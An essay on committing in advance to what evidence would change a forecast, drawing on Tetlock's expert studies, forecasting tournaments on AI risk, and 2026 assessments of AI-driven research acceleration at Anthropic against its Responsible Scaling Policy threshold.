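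Some hedgehogs did worse than the average suggests. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that in some of the exercises they became more confident after a result that should have made them less confident.

LeCompte lists seven kinds of excuse that experts gave for failed forecasts:

- The test of the forecast was flawed.
- An unlikely outside shock had interfered.
- The predicted event had almost happened.
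- The forecast was right but the timing was wrong.
- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was just bad luck.

Sencer and Millar defended the swine flu program by arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. This is an example of the "right mistake," and it may also be correct. A decision can be right even if the event it guarded against never happens, and a forecast that nearly came true is less discredited than one that was never close. But experts applied these allowances selectively. Many said that a near miss should not count against them, but according to Collins, almost none said the same for people who had wrongly predicted something else. Hedgehogs relied on these excuses more than foxes did.

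Tetlock's figures cover only experts who had committed themselves in advance, so they show that a stated condition often fails to move people as far as it should, but not whether the same experts would have moved even less without one. Collins points out that the experts were filling in a survey, probably answered many questions off the top of their heads, and faced no public embarrassment for being wrong. People who had thought hard about their conditions might keep to them better, while officials with a reputation to protect might keep to them worse.

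### Experiments on setting the standard first

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of an advance commitment, although neither involved forecasts of world events. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess a man or a woman for a job such as police chief. The applicants had different strengths, such as street experience or a good formal education. Participants tended to favor the man for police chief by deciding that the job required whatever qualifications he had. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

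This is good evidence that people adjust their standards to reach a conclusion they prefer, and that fixing the standard first can prevent it. It bears on Alexander's question only by analogy, because the participants applied their criteria almost immediately to an imaginary applicant, while a forecaster may wait months for an event that only partly matches the condition. A repeat of the experiment might also find less bias to remove. In *On the Trajectory of Discrimination*, Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2023) analyzed 44 years of field experiments on hiring and found that discrimination against women applying for traditionally male jobs had declined and was no longer detectable in the most recent decade.

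Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), studied people who keep putting money into a failing choice. Participants in a business exercise chose which of a brewery's products to support, learned that their choice had done badly, and then decided how to divide more money. Those who had set minimum targets, understanding that missing them would mean a change of policy, committed less to the failing product. Simonson and Staw also reduced overcommitment by telling participants that they would be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its results.

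A minimum target of this kind is very close to an answer to Alexander's question about a plan, because it specifies the evidence, the threshold and the consequence. The experiment is therefore the most relevant evidence that such an answer can change what people do. But it was a short exercise with imaginary money and a clear measure of failure, whereas the swine flu advisers had nothing as simple as a sales figure to check. The finding about how people are judged may matter as much for officials, since Sencer's colleagues had worried about blame in 1976.

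Research on forecasting tournaments offers weaker support. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a paper with nearly the same title as Heuer's book, covers a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. People who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. But nobody had assigned them to write down what would change their forecasts, and the frequent updaters may simply have followed the news more closely or cared more about the contest.

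Tests of Heuer's wider procedure are less encouraging. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), compared analysts newly trained in analysis of competing hypotheses with untrained analysts from the same intake. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones were slightly more accurate in their final probabilities. The result shows that a sensible-sounding procedure can fail to improve judgment, but we can infer little from it about Heuer's last step, because the task involved weighing evidence already at hand.

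Imagining how a forecast might fail can even make it worse. Tetlock had some experts break a question, such as whether Canada would split up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but according to Collins the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 for the foxes, because each story seemed more plausible once they had pictured it. When the foxes then adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Writing down two or three conditions is a much smaller exercise, but a forecaster who lists twenty could have the same problem.

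### Can people explain their conditions away?

Tetlock's hedgehogs are the main reason to doubt that naming conditions in advance is enough to change minds. They had stated how each outcome should change their confidence, but when the outcome came, they found reasons not to count it. Someone who wrote in March 1976 that a quiet summer would end the case for mass vaccination could similarly have said in September that the virus was merely late.

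Heuer would reply that a written condition at least makes this visible. He valued his table partly as an "audit trail" that lets other people find exactly where they disagree. Tetlock's study supports him, because nobody could have calculated that hedgehogs moved 19 percent of the way without a record of their first forecasts. Memory is a poor substitute for that record, since Tetlock found that experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. People who have misremembered their own forecast will not notice that they have changed the standard for judging it.

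But the record mainly helps people other than its author. Tetlock's experts knew that a researcher had their original numbers, and the hedgehogs still barely changed their minds. A written condition therefore works best when somebody else can check it and act on the result, which nobody can do for a private belief. For example, an official can start or stop a program when a trigger is reached, even if the expert who helped set the trigger has thought of an excuse to ignore it.

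Forecasters can rule out some of the excuses beforehand by writing down how late an event may come before the forecast counts as wrong, and whether a near miss will count in its favor. Outside shocks and bad luck are harder to exclude, because sometimes they are the correct explanation.

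## How do AI forecasters ask what would change their minds?

People who forecast AI usually look for cruxes. A crux is a claim that someone's belief depends on, so changing their mind about the claim would change the belief. For someone who expects slow progress, one crux might be that AI can improve only by learning from the real world. Nobody can observe that directly, but a signpost for it might be how fast a company's models improve once AI does most of the research. An answer to Alexander's question must also include a date and a new plan or prediction.

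The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed double crux, a technique for two people who disagree. In Duncan Sabien's account, each person lists claims that would change their mind, and the two compare lists until they find one that would move them both. Suppose Ana expects AI to transform the economy within ten years and Ben does not. Ana would drop her forecast if automated AI research stalled for lack of real-world data, and Ben would drop his if it did not stall. They can then look for evidence about whether a lack of data will stall the research, instead of arguing about the economy in general. The technique doesn't require them to say when they expect to know the answer.

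### Twenty-two forecasters look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, tried something similar with a larger group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The two groups disagreed about the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

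| Median chance of catastrophe | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Concerned | 25 percent | 20 percent |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

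Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it did not.

They scored the questions in two ways. One, the "value of information", measures how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast, given how likely they think each answer is. For example, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and see a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their forecast would rise to 28 percent if this happens and fall to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. This question is about as informative as the concerned group's best ones, but on the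 study's scale it scores only 2 percent as high as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

A question's "value of discrimination" is how much closer two people would expect their forecasts to be once they knew its answer. In the report's ideal example, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it did not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about the chance of catastrophe.

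The participants found nothing close to this. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

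Part of the reason is that a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent. The groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned participants wanted to know whether anyone would solve alignment (making AI behave as people intend), while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems.

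For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The concerned group would watch five named alignment researchers, and the skeptics would watch superforecasters. Following good judges makes sense because they may have seen something new, but those judges still need to answer Alexander's question themselves.

The scoring also gives a low rank to questions about unlikely events that would matter a great deal. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The question scored poorly because the skeptics thought this very unlikely, but someone planning a response to AI would still want it on the list.

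According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the questions will resolve in 2030, so it is too early to say whether participants will change their forecasts as much as they predicted. METR could report dangerous abilities at any time, but a "no", which would reassure the concerned group, becomes final only at the deadline. A government that has to regulate AI before then could adjust its estimate a little after each year without such a report, much as officials could have adjusted theirs in the summer of 1976, but a question with a single deadline doesn't show how large each adjustment should be.

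### One branch of a conditional tree

The institute has a related project on "conditional trees," which it builds from experts' forecasts. Each fork in a tree is an event that may or may not happen. Forecasters estimate the chance of the event, then forecast the final outcome again assuming the event has happened. The project aims to find the events that are most informative about the risk from AI.

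METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a separate pilot study run with the institute, provides figures for one such branch. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, counting both increased computing power and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters.

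The question was whether AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Assuming it did, the experts' median forecast was 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 18 percent, so most of the gap between the groups disappeared. The forecast for the case where AI fails follows by arithmetic. Suppose a superforecaster at 8 percent thinks AI has a 25 percent chance of succeeding, and would move to 18 percent if it did. To be consistent, that person must move to a little under 5 percent if it fails.

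The forecasters agreed much less about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each of four such outcomes, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. Success on month-long projects would therefore settle much of their dispute about the speed of progress, but very little of their dispute about its consequences.

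Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a result and gives faster progress a 20 percent chance can raise that chance to at most about 22 percent when the result arrives, if their forecasts are consistent. One participant also expected developers to train to the test, even if unintentionally, so a high score might not mean broader skill.

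### A failed search for disagreement

Benchmarks caused the same trouble in a better-known dispute. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year the two sides wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

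Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think high scores would mean that AI could replace, for example, software engineers. The *AI 2027* team accepted that there was a gap between scores and real work but thought it was smaller, and they considered RE-Bench important evidence of how close AI was to automating research. The same score could therefore leave both sides' views unchanged.

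They did agree on one observation that would separate their views. If developers built and deployed "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can) within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. This condition is clear and has a date, but a government that waited for it would learn which forecast was right only after the event it needed to prepare for.

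Narayanan and Kapoor also gave an earlier condition. They doubt that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI makes better AI, will lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's design cannot remove bottlenecks in the outside world. But in a passage that Asterisk reprints, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved." They don't say how much of the research an AI would have to do for RSI to count as achieved, or how much less confident they would then be in their thesis.

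The statement also includes a shared prediction that was soon tested. Both sides expected that, until strong AGI arrived, automating parts of AI research would speed up total progress, "but not dramatically so," though they did not give a number for "dramatically."

### The forecasts of November 2026

A year later METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the work. Over 11 weeks a small team examined internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4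 when they included other companies' models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher." This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the METR report the biggest single reason for the change. Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had been the soonest, with an even chance of arrival before 2029. Now every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial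 deliberate slowdown.

They had partly said beforehand that such evidence would count. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named their favorite new basis for forecasting, which was how much AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. Until then they had relied on METR's "time horizons," which measure the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knew what length would mean that AI could replace human programmers, or whether any length would. METR's November figure was for overall progress, not only coding, but it was similar evidence.

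Their model also implied how much they should change their forecast. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept the model's existing settings and selected only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Anyone with the model could have worked out in August what a 1.7-fold speed-up in November would imply. That is nearly a complete answer to Alexander's question, because it includes the evidence, a date, a threshold and a new forecast, though nobody had written it out as a commitment.

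A result this unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so their final forecast depended on judgment too.

Tetlock's hedgehogs accepted evidence for their theory and explained away evidence against it. Three of these authors, however, moved their median dates for strong AGI later between publishing *AI 2027* and signing the joint statement, from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then found that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts had begun to shorten again. This record suggests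 that they respond to unwelcome evidence, although it can't show that the move in November was the right size.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed their predictions, but that many people were skeptical. Because of the redactions, outsiders had to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they could not see, much as the participants in 2023 had planned to rely on experts they trusted. A skeptic could reasonably point to the low end of METR's range, or to its focus on well-defined tasks, but if the skeptic didn't set a threshold beforehand, it is hard to tell whether the objection is sound or an excuse.

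### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety precautions to what its models can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version that took effect in July 2026. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is plausibly the cause.

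In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

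In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

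The words "or expects" matter because a change of pace takes time to measure. If the pace of progress doubles and a company waits for a full year of data to confirm it, by then it will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that measurement is also getting harder.

Overall progress is also a late sign of what is happening inside a company. Cotra notes that models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, research work would have to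 go four to nine times as fast to speed up algorithmic progress two to three times. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

A threshold based on researchers' speed would therefore give Anthropic an earlier warning, but the evidence would be weaker than what it could get later, because researchers' speed is harder to measure reliably. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey on this subject, citing the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

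The "or expects" clause lets Anthropic act on the early evidence. It should also have made the difference between 1.97 and 2 almost irrelevant in August, because a company just short of the threshold and still accelerating should expect to cross it soon. But an expectation is harder for METR to check than a measured rate of progress, which it can compare with the company's data, because an expectation depends partly on what the company chooses to say. Cotra's summary of the policy gives no probability or time limit for "expects." A company wanting to delay could admit that a doubling was possible and still say it did not expect one. A stricter clause might apply when the company sees at least an even chance of doubling its pace within six months. METR could then ask to see the company's internal forecasts and compare them with its public statement.
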